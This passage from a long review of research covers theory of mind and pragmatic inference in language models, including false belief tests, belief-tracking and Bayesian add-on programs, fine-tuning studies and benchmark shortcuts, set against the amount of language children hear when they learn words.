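Snapshots saved during training show the order in which a model acquires its abilities. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared false belief performance with performance on BLiMP, a set of tests covering 67 grammatical phenomena. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored above 80% on grammar within its first 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but needed at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on the false belief stories. These token counts come from the paper's appendix, because the main text gives inconsistent percentages for the two points. Grammar scores then stayed high, while false belief scores rose and fell for the rest of pretraining.

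In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models, to study how model size and amount of training text combine. The Pythia models learned from about 300 billion tokens, against four to five trillion for OLMo 2. They stayed at chance on the stories throughout training, even with 12 billion parameters. So did the OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, although it had seen over ten times as much text as any Pythia model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. It seems that a model needs both size and a lot of text, so more text alone isn't enough for a small model, though the two families also differ in what text they learned from.

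The 13-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose late in pretraining. Its accuracy on implicit false belief passages rose suddenly, but its accuracy on explicit true belief passages dropped at the same time. A growing tendency to choose the old place would produce both changes, so at least part of what looks like a new ability may be a change in the model's default answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still mostly chose the new place when the character had seen the move and the passage ended with "goes to get".

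Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, commonly followed by direct preference optimisation, which uses people's choices between two responses. Rivière and colleagues found that these stages clearly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on implicit false belief passages but hardly changed its results on explicit ones. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' wider sample, training on instructions also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of last sentence. But post-training made the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 worse on true belief passages.

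### Who moved the wine

To work out what David believes, a reader has to know where the wine was, where it went and who moved it. To test whether the 13-billion-parameter model kept track of these facts, Rivière and colleagues replaced the last sentence of each passage with one about what had happened, such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the…" or "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was…"

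The model learned to complete such sentences correctly earlier in training than sentences about beliefs, and it ended up completing them more accurately too. This is the order one would expect if tracking beliefs depends on tracking facts. The exception was sentences about who had originally put the wine in the garage, which the model tended to complete with Marta, who had moved it, instead of David. This error persisted throughout pretraining, and rewording the sentences to differ as little as possible didn't remove it.

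The model also did badly when the passage ended with Marta's belief. She moved the wine herself, so she must know it is in the fridge, regardless of what David saw. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the…", the model tended to choose the garage. It was more likely to do so when David had missed the move, as if it were attributing his false belief to her. Yet it could usually identify that Marta had moved the wine and where it had ended up.

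Ullman had found much the same in GPT-3.5 with Mark and the cat. The model gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking that the cat was in its old place, but only 54% to his looking for it there, so the larger error followed the word "thinks". These answers are hard to reconcile with a model that keeps a separate record of what each character knows. They fit better with looser habits, where the model rates the old place as more likely for every character once one of them has missed something. Rivière and colleagues likewise suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability.

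### What mid-sized models can't show

Most of the models in these studies have between one and 32 billion parameters, and many date from 2024 or earlier. An appendix to the 41-model study covers seven larger models, mostly with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, compared with a third of the main sample. However, their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 or fully accounted for people's answers.

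We can't reliably predict from these results how well the leading commercial models would do. Larger models generally did better, which suggests that much larger ones would do better still, but the 70-billion-parameter models show that size alone doesn't guarantee it. The bias caused by "thinks" grew with size across the 41 models, so it might be worst in the largest ones, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 handled explicit true belief passages better than the 13-billion-parameter one. We also can't assume that the leading models make the same errors about Marta, because Rivière and colleagues traced them closely in only one model.

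Trott and his co-authors deliberately left out closed commercial models. Those models might well do better, but their developers don't say exactly what they trained them on or what other software helps produce the answers. A perfect score from such a model would show that the finished system can handle the stories, but not whether it learned to do so from text prediction. Results from mid-sized open models are therefore better evidence of what pretraining teaches than of what language models can do.

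### Working out what a speaker means

The wine stories test whether a model can track what a character believes. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies how models become able to infer what a speaker intends, which is closer to the ability that Tomasello thinks children use to learn words. However, its models have already learned the words and only have to infer why a speaker chose them.

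In one of their examples, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could reply, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is frank and the second is a joke that assumes some familiarity. The model has to explain in a paragraph what the speaker intends by one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other.

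GPT-4o drafted 1,298 dialogues with reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept only the 650 that all three approved. They used each dialogue twice, once for each reply. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored each answer out of ten against the approved explanation.

Yu and colleagues tested 22 models. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about six out of ten, and preference-optimised models generally scored eight or more. More pretraining text also seemed to help. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, pretrained on about four trillion, scored 6.13.

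GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of the same model's training and chose the better one. The table shows how often it chose the explanation from the later stage.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning against base | Preference optimisation against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 43.2% | 92.3% |
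| OLMoE | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.3% | 90.4% |

In Yu and colleagues' table, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did worse after supervised fine-tuning than before it, although they write that each stage improves on the one before in every model family and at every size. After preference optimisation, the model beat its base version in 85.8% of comparisons.

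The measured gains depend on how accurately GPT-4.1 scored the answers. Two people rated a sample, and their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at about 0.85 for base models and models after supervised fine-tuning, but at only 0.65 for models after preference optimisation, which got the highest scores. The test format also favours post-trained models. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so it could understand the joke about Fridays and still explain it badly. The researchers used a prompt designed to get better answers from base models and told GPT-4.1 to ignore formatting, but that can't fully separate understanding a speaker from explaining what the speaker meant. The ranking of the training stages is probably right, but the size of the gains is less certain.

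In a simpler test that needs no judge, the model reads a question and an indirect reply and says whether the reply means yes or no. In a 2023 study, Ruis and colleagues found that only models trained on examples of instructions did much better than chance on it. GPT-3's base model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7%. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with newer base models. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 71.7%, the 32-billion version 75.5%, and even a Qwen 3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%.

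This is the better evidence that pretraining alone teaches some pragmatic inference, though newer models may have seen some of the questions, which have been public since 2020. It also suggests that understanding speakers and tracking beliefs develop separately. Guessing would give 50% on both the yes-or-no test and the wine stories. The base 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 72% on the yes-or-no test, but its four scores on the wine stories at the end of pretraining average only 57%.

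## What happens when social reasoning is added to a language model

After pretraining, mid-sized language models are still unreliable at tracking what characters believe. Researchers have tried to improve this by running a program alongside the model, training the model on stories about beliefs, and building new networks around assumptions about minds. Many of these methods produce large gains on the tests they were designed for, but it is harder to show that the gains carry over to a different kind of test, as one would expect if the system had acquired a general skill.

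### A program that records who believes what

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, tracked beliefs outside the language model. In one of their stories, Alice leaves some celery in a basket and goes out, and Bob then moves it to a box. When asked where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, GPT-3 and ChatGPT both chose the box, but the correct answer is the basket.

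Their program, SymbolicToM, reads the story one sentence at a time. It keeps a record of the real situation, a record of each character's beliefs, and a record of what each character takes the others to believe. For each sentence it does the following:

1. It asks a language model to state the result, such as "The celery is in the box."
2. It adds this fact to the record of the real situation and finds any older facts that contradict it.
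3. It works out who witnessed the change, by counting everyone in the same place as a witness.
4. It updates a character's beliefs only if that character was a witness. It updates Bob's view of Alice's beliefs only if both of them were.

| Record | After Alice's move | After Bob's move |
|---|---|---|
| Real situation | Basket | Box |
| Alice's beliefs | Basket | Basket |
| Bob's beliefs | Basket | Box |
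| Bob's view of Alice's beliefs | Basket | Basket |

To answer the question, the program selects the last record, retrieves the sentences it is based on and gives them to the model with the question "Where is the celery?" The model only has to read a short passage, because the program has already done the reasoning about minds.

The program raised GPT-3's accuracy by 38 percentage points, to 92%, on ToMi, a large set of computer-generated stories like this one. Sclar and colleagues then wrote three sets of stories with new plots and used them to compare the program with a smaller GPT-3 model that had scored 98.5% on ToMi after they trained it on those stories.

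| System | Two stories joined together | Three active characters | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 model trained on ToMi | 51 | 68 | 32 |
| GPT-4 alone | 58 | 62 | 97 |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The program kept its gain on new plots, while the trained model lost most of its gain. But the new plots still consist of people entering and leaving rooms and moving objects. When Sclar and colleagues reworded the sentences, the program made more mistakes updating its records. Its witness rule would also fail in ordinary text, since a person who is in the USA doesn't see everything that happens there. The records contain only beliefs about the state of the world, so the program can't represent what anybody wants or means.

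*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a later, simpler version of the idea that uses two prompts. The first asks the model to list each character's beliefs, with the time and evidence for each, and the second asks it to answer from that list. How this method compares with other prompting methods varies by model.

### Adding Bayesian inference about goals and beliefs

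Other programs infer what people believe and want from what they do, as in the example of Maxi walking to the cupboard. Researchers call this inverse planning (*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, 2025). In older systems, a researcher had to list the possible goals and beliefs for each situation, but a language model can now suggest them.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method called thought-tracing. The language model proposes several guesses about a person's state of mind, and each guess has a weight. After each action, the model estimates how likely the action would be if each guess were true, and a program adjusts the weights. Suppose a woman enters a kitchen and the program gives equal weight to two guesses, that she wants coffee and that she wants to wash up. She takes a clean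 mug from the cupboard. If the model rates this 60% likely for someone who wants coffee and 10% likely for someone who wants to wash up, the weights become 0.86 and 0.14.

The same approach can help a robot and a person build something together. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), each sees the design from a different side, so the robot doesn't know exactly what the person is trying to build. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible design and compares the predictions with what the person has done. The model is therefore inferring the person's intention, whereas SymbolicToM tracks only beliefs.

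Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also automated the choice of which mental states to consider. In one of their examples, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. Without her knowledge, a monkey nibbles the petals. She then starts arranging a bouquet with the roses, and the question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM first considers only what she could observe and believe, which leaves the probability at 0.5. It then scores this explanation:

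U = −H − C.

H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is, and C is a small penalty for each mental state in the explanation. With two equally likely answers, H is 0.693, the highest it can be. C is 0.04, so U is −0.733, below the −0.693 that the program requires. AutoToM therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is much more likely to use roses she thinks are fresh. If the language model put the chances of her using them at 90% if she thinks they are fresh and 10% if she doesn't, the probability that she believes they are fresh would rise to 0.9. H would fall to about 0.33, a drop much larger than the added penalty.

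AutoToM used GPT-4o for all these estimates, so a comparison with GPT-4o alone shows what the program contributed.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 |

The gain was smallest on BigToM, which has short stories like Kavya's, and largest on MMToM-QA, which has very long descriptions and asks about the goals and beliefs of people moving around a home. One program improved the score on five different tests without a researcher adapting it to each, which is better evidence of a general gain than SymbolicToM's success on variations of one plot. But the program depends on a good language model to estimate the probabilities, has to call the model several times for each question, and sometimes proposes irrelevant mental states.

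Zhang and colleagues built in little more than the assumptions that people act on their goals and beliefs and that beliefs depend on what people observe. All the information about florists, roses and monkeys came from GPT-4o's ordinary training. Chandra and colleagues think the human mind may have a similar division. The mental language they propose contains no facts about whether people can walk through walls or how to play noughts and crosses, so those facts must come from elsewhere.

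### Training on theory-of-mind tests

A developer could instead train the model itself, so that it needs no outside program. One method is supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with the right answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question, a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar responses more likely.

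Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether training a model on social reasoning questions teaches it a general skill. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on 3,200 questions, mostly in the style of a test called Hi-ToM. Its questions nest beliefs, as in "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" The training questions nested beliefs up to three deep. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 18% to 94.5% on questions four deep, and from 55% to 81% on ToMi, a test it had not trained on. GPT-4o scored 46% and 62% respectively.

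The models may not have learned to reason about minds, though. As a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, its written reasoning shrank by 88%. Supervised fine-tuning, which did not reward reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues suspected that models could solve these tests without simulating anyone's state of mind.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a similar 7-billion-parameter model on seven combinations of three tests, then gave it another test, OpenToM. It scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before this training, so the training made no real difference.

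| Depth of nesting | Untrained | After training on depths 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% |

The trained model did better on deeper questions, and best at a depth that was not in its training data. Working through the beliefs one by one should make deeper questions harder, so Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting some regularity in how the stories were generated.

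Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a shortcut for answering questions about nested beliefs, such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" The answer is nearly always wherever the beans were when Nathan left, so a model can ignore Emma and Jack. This rule correctly answers 95% of the questions in the Hi-ToM test, and 99% of those with three or four levels of nested belief. They looked for such shortcuts in eight popular tests and found them in four: Hi-ToM, ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM.

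Shortcuts in the tests explain most of the disagreement between the two 2025 studies. Both teams trained their models on tests with shortcuts. Lu and colleagues then measured transfer mainly on tests that also have shortcuts, whereas Sarangi and Salam used OpenToM, in which Zhong and colleagues found none. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its score on that test rose from 62% to 94%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to 35%.

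They then trained the same model on OpenToM and tested it on other questions from that set.

| Method | Score on OpenToM |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.4% |
| Untrained model with AutoToM | 56.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% |

Training beat AutoToM, the run-time program, by a wide margin, but only the trained models had practised on the same kind of question. AutoToM also gained much less here than it did with GPT-4o. Zhong and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with written reasoning improved scores on other clean tests, so the 2025 failures seem to come at least partly from the training data rather than the method. They also found that questions about intentions were much less prone to shortcuts than questions about where a character believes something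 is.

In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (October 2026) built in more of the reasoning. They started from the finding that models can often say what a character believes but fail to use that belief to predict what the character will do. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Oh and colleagues rewarded models for writing an if-then rule before answering. For this story, the rule might be that if Noor thinks the pitcher still holds oat milk, she will make the customer's drink with it. Across four tests and several model sizes, models trained this way averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for models trained by reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning and 45.5% for models given neither kind of training.

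They tested the models on new questions from the same four tests, including Hi-ToM and ToMi. For the largest model, the rules added 12 points on Hi-ToM and 10.5 on ToMi, but less than two on each of the other tests, where it had little room to improve. The training also rewarded any rule containing the word "if", whether or not the rule was true. Rules from the larger models helped GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions, so they contained useful information, but a rule like Noor's almost reveals the answer.

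### Training on what speakers mean

All of these studies concern beliefs more than what speakers mean. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) studied pragmatic inference, such as recognizing that someone who answers "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means yes. They trained models with one to two billion parameters on such exchanges. Some models were trained only on whether each reply meant yes or no, and others were also trained on a written explanation of why.

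The explanations raised accuracy by about 11 points. The researchers then tested the models on pragmatic tasks they had not trained on, such as working out what a sentence takes for granted. Models trained with explanations did about 16% better than models trained only on answers. This is one of the clearer cases of a gain carrying over to a new kind of task, but the models trained only on answers may have learned little that would help them elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations, so the small models were learning from a larger model that could already explain the replies.

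### Networks built around assumptions about minds

In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) set out to build human inductive biases into an ordinary language-model network through its training data. They trained it only on Sally-and-Anne stories with questions about what one character believes, and it learned to answer these almost perfectly. They then asked it what one character thinks another believes. With three containers to choose from, it was right 56% to 79% of the time, depending on how complicated the story was, compared with 33% for guessing. Networks with about a billion parameters scored above 80%.

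Wang and Wang take this to mean that a network can go from simple to nested beliefs without first acquiring general knowledge or reasoning skills. However, a network that ignored one of the names in the question would also beat chance, because two characters in a story often believe the same thing. Even if the skill is real, the network can only answer questions about such stories.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) is designed to test whether a program can discern other agents' goals, preferences and actions, which is closer to intention-reading. It builds on infant research, including evidence that infants keep track of the goals behind people's actions.

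*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) proposes a Bayesian model to solve the benchmark. Like AutoToM, this model starts with assumptions about how goals lead to actions, so it should need less data than a neural network that has to learn them. That advantage would matter much more to an infant, who has seen little of the world, than to a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

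### Training that does not target social reasoning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems at length before answering, mainly in mathematics and programming. If these "reasoning models" also get better at theory of mind, the improvement is emergent, unless their developers trained them on theory-of-mind tests without saying so.

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, provide a baseline. They gave 11 models stories about false beliefs, lies, sarcasm and bluffing, as well as a test of beliefs and intentions nested several deep. For comparison, 37 children aged 7 and 8 answered questions about the stories, and 36 children aged 9 and 10 took the nesting test. The base models mostly failed, while the best instruction-trained GPT models often beat the children. The researchers suggested that instruction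 training helps because it rewards cooperative communication, which requires a model to take its partner into account. If so, ordinary post-training already contains some social training, although nobody designed it to teach theory of mind.

In January 2026, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave the same tests to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*). The models made almost no mistakes on the false belief stories, and GPT-5 interpreted every lie, joke and double bluff correctly. Sclar and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that making models larger would not by itself give them theory of mind. The newer models have advantages besides size, but none of them needed a belief tracker for these stories.

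De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new questions based on Ullman's altered stories, because the originals may be in newer models' training data. Claude got 10 right when it reasoned first and 7 when it didn't. In one question, a man puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that he would believe the label, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models use the abilities they already have more reliably, but doesn't give them new ones. This is plausible, but 14 questions are few, and switching reasoning off doesn't undo the effects of reasoning training.

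Every model failed two of the alterations. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, a character called Adu puts a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Another possible explanation is that they recognise a famous plot and don't check the details. Either way, the mistake resembles GPT-4's difficulty, in Pi and colleagues' study, with working out what characters know from what they can see. Newer leading models may no longer make it.

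Results on larger tests suggest that some of the improvement comes from a change in the models' default answer. The table shows scores that *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* reported for a reworded version of ToMi. All the models except GPT-4o are OpenAI reasoning models, and "effort" sets how much they reason.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
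|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief questions but much worse on true-belief questions, so its average stayed the same. Smaller models make a similar mistake after the word "thinks", choosing the object's old location regardless of what the character saw. ToMi's official answers are not always reliable. For one plot, Sclar and colleagues found that 80% of people agreed with the official answer when the story was about a hat and a box, but only 20% did when it was about an apple and a pantry, because people assume that a pantry is in the kitchen. Some of the reasoning models' errors may therefore be sensible readings of an ambiguous story.

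General training also appears to have caught up with the Bayesian programs on at least one test, as Sutton's argument would lead one to expect. On MMToM-QA, AutoToM raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, from 44% to 75.5%. Another team found that o1 scored 76.5% without any such program, and GPT-4o scored 56.5%. The two teams prepared the questions differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. With high effort, o1 scored 95% on beliefs but 59% on goals, so adding knowledge of how people pursue goals might still help.

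*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) suggests how a model might pass false belief tasks without a special component for reasoning about minds. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it examined, one group of internal components detects when a representation no longer matches the world, and another retrieves the answer. The comparison tasks included stories about outdated photographs, which show where something used to be, and tasks with no natural language. Sahin and colleagues conclude that much of the model's success comes from general mechanisms for detecting such mismatches, though it may also have some that are specific to beliefs. The general mechanisms could improve with any training that requires a model to keep track of outdated information.

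A language model can answer a question about a story correctly and still misunderstand what the characters believe. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write down every relevant belief in 895 stories, instead of answering one question about each. The best model classified beliefs with 86% accuracy when the researchers supplied them, but the best F score was only 62 out of 100 when models had to find the beliefs themselves. Part of that shortfall may come from the reference answers, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote after the researchers had checked its work on 21 stories.

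The models had particular trouble working out who has access to which information. SymbolicToM handles this step for a model by determining who witnessed each event, so a belief tracker could still be useful even though leading models now pass the classic tests. Researchers could test this by adding one to a current leading model and using stories that involve more than people moving objects between rooms.

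## Whether evidence about children carries over to models trained on text

The way children learn words doesn't settle whether intention-reading should be designed into a language model. The usual argument for designing it in is that toddlers learn words by working out what speakers mean, so a machine that has to learn language should be able to do the same. But something that helps children may not be the only way to learn, and a learner may acquire an ability it needs instead of starting with it. Samuelson and Smith, for example, think children become sensitive to intentions partly by learning words.

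Supporters of building in intention understanding can argue that children need far less language than models do, so the way children learn is worth copying. Sceptics can answer that a model doesn't need to copy children, because it has far more text and a different task. To judge these arguments, we need to know how much language each learner gets and how similar their tasks are.

### How much language children and models get

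Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by recording samples and extrapolating. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates between 100,000 and a million words a month, or about 5 to 48 million by age four. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses a narrower range of 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech the child overhears, or 8 to 28 million by age four. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) compares three estimates for age five, which together range from 6 to 60 million words.

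A typical 13-year-old may have encountered around 100 million words, according to *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025). In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for much of the past 10 to 15 years could have encountered 400 million words.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens of training text to do reliably better than chance on the false belief stories. An English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so this is about 225 billion words.

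| Learner | Words received |
|---|---|
| Child of four, about when most children pass | 5 to 48 million |
| Typical 13-year-old | About 100 million |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | Up to about 400 million |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters), when it first beats chance reliably | At least 225 billion |

The model had therefore received at least 2,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old, and between about 4,700 and 47,000 times as much as a four-year-old. Beating chance is also a weak test, since this model was still not far above chance at the end of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues saw clear improvement only late in training runs of four to five trillion tokens, and using that point for the comparison would make the gap more than ten times larger.

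These figures probably exaggerate how inefficiently the models learn. OLMo 2's training text includes computer code, mathematical proofs and academic papers, which contain little about what people believe. A model might need much less text if most of it were about people. The figures also leave out everything children learn from other than words. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott et al.) likewise concludes that people learn more from each word than models do, but not necessarily more from all the information they receive.

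Frank's 2023 article offers three possible explanations for children's efficiency. Evolution may have given them some knowledge of objects, agents and events. They also see, hear and touch the things people talk about. And much of the language they hear comes from conversations in which they take part. Only the third explanation and the part of the first about agents concern understanding people, so building intention-reading into a model might copy a minor cause of children's efficiency.

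### Why a later word counts for more

Children also learn words more efficiently as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. To measure this change, Frank's 2026 study used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese.

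The study treats each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears it. The log-odds that a child says a word are her ability minus the word's difficulty, and her ability grows with age:

ability = ξ + κ × log(age / reference age) + constant.

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns in general, and κ is how steeply her ability rises. If κ is 1, each hearing adds the same amount at every age, and if it is greater than 1, later hearings add more. Frank estimated that κ is between 10.6 and 13.3.

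Suppose a 20-month-old has a 10% chance of saying "spoon". Her chance at 24 months would be about 12% if κ were 1, but about 43% with κ at 10.6.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ values clustered around 1, so training on the kind of language children hear was not enough to make them learn as children do.

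Intention-reading could be one reason for the acceleration, since children get better at inferring what speakers mean. But their memory and processing speed also improve, and the words and grammar they already know help them interpret new sentences. The study can't separate these causes because it only fits curves to vocabulary reports. Those reports also partly reflect children becoming more talkative.

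### Which parts of the child's problem a text model faces

A text model only has to predict which words come next. It is never shown the toys, so it doesn't have to determine whether "duck" means the rubber duck, the ball or the colour yellow.

| What the learner has to work out | Child | Model trained on text | Model trained on video, or a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one word ends and the next begins | Yes | Mostly not, because spaces mark it | Only if it learns from sound |
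| Which thing in view a word names | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether the speaker means anything in view | Yes | No | Yes |
| What somebody means beyond the literal words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the people in a scene or story know | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Baldwin's bucket experiment and Tomasello's "gazzer" experiment both test how children connect a new word with the right object. The best evidence that children use intention-reading therefore concerns a problem that text models don't have. Bender and Koller would say that the models have avoided this problem without solving it, and so don't know what a word like "duck" refers to. Even if they are right, building gaze-following into a text model would not help, because text contains no gaze.

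Models trained on text still have to work out what people mean. If a user writes "it still doesn't work", the model has to infer what "it" is and that the user wants another solution, not sympathy. The evidence on children applies less directly here, because toddlers in word-learning experiments are working out what a word refers to, whereas the model has already learned the words.

Reading about a scene also differs from watching one. As Hu and colleagues explain, a child who watches Sally and Anne decides what to look at, but a reader gets only what the writer chose to mention. Readers reasonably assume that the writer had a reason for mentioning it. Writers therefore do some of the selecting for text models, but the models also have to judge why a detail is there. Writers also leave out what everyone takes for granted, so common events may be rare in text.

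Models that learn from video have to link words to things, as children do. This is a serious problem, since Tan and colleagues estimated that only about one utterance in eight closely matched what the child could see. Captioned pictures are much easier to learn from because people usually write captions to describe the picture. A robot that hears "put that over there" has to use the speaker's gaze or gestures, much as a toddler does. It can also hold up a cup and see whether the speaker nods, which a network trained on recordings can't do. The child evidence is therefore more relevant to robots than to chatbots, although Vong and colleagues' network learned some words from video without any component for reading intentions.

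### Why built-in bias matters more when data are few

Suppose a child is deciding whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "animal", and she only ever hears it when there is a rabbit. Each hearing is then better evidence for "rabbit", because people would also use a word for animals about goats and birds. Say it is twice as probable if the word means "rabbit". After *n* hearings,

odds of "rabbit" = starting odds × 2ⁿ.

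The table shows how sure three learners would be that the word means "rabbit". One starts with no preference, while each of the other two starts by thinking one meaning is nine times as likely as the other.

| Hearings | No preference | Prefers "rabbit" | Prefers "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 95% | 18% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.7% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.1% |

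The right bias adds 28 percentage points after one hearing but almost nothing after ten. The wrong bias does a lot of harm early and very little later. This is the statistical reason for Sutton's advice to rely on general methods when data and computing power are plentiful. It also explains why a bias towards other people's intentions could be valuable to a toddler but nearly useless to a model that reads trillions of words.

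The argument fails when the data don't distinguish between the possibilities. If the choice is between "rabbit" and "rabbit parts", for example, more data never changes the starting odds. Something similar may happen with beliefs. A model could learn that people look where they last saw a thing, or that characters in stories look in the old place. Both rules predict that Maxi will go to the cupboard. Only stories in which he watches his mother move the chocolate can distinguish the two rules, and writers have little reason to tell them. If such stories are rare, a mild bias towards keeping track of what people see could still help a very large model. This might explain why OLMo 2 often chose the old place after "thinks" even when the character had watched the move, but no study has measured how rare these stories are.

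### Models trained on a child's share of language

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. The original corpus was mostly transcribed speech, and about 40% of it came from sources for children or suitable for them. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* explains that researchers have transcribed fewer than 10 million words of speech addressed to children, so the organisers had to add other material, such as children's books and simplified English.

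The winning entries in the first round used a modified network design and scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, but this mostly didn't help. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews evidence that models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from amounts of text plausible for a child. For example, they can learn that "are" agrees with "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are here", even though "cabinet" is closer. So a model may not need much more language than a child to learn a good deal of grammar. Learning about beliefs is harder, since OLMo 2 mastered grammar long before it could do better than chance on false belief stories.

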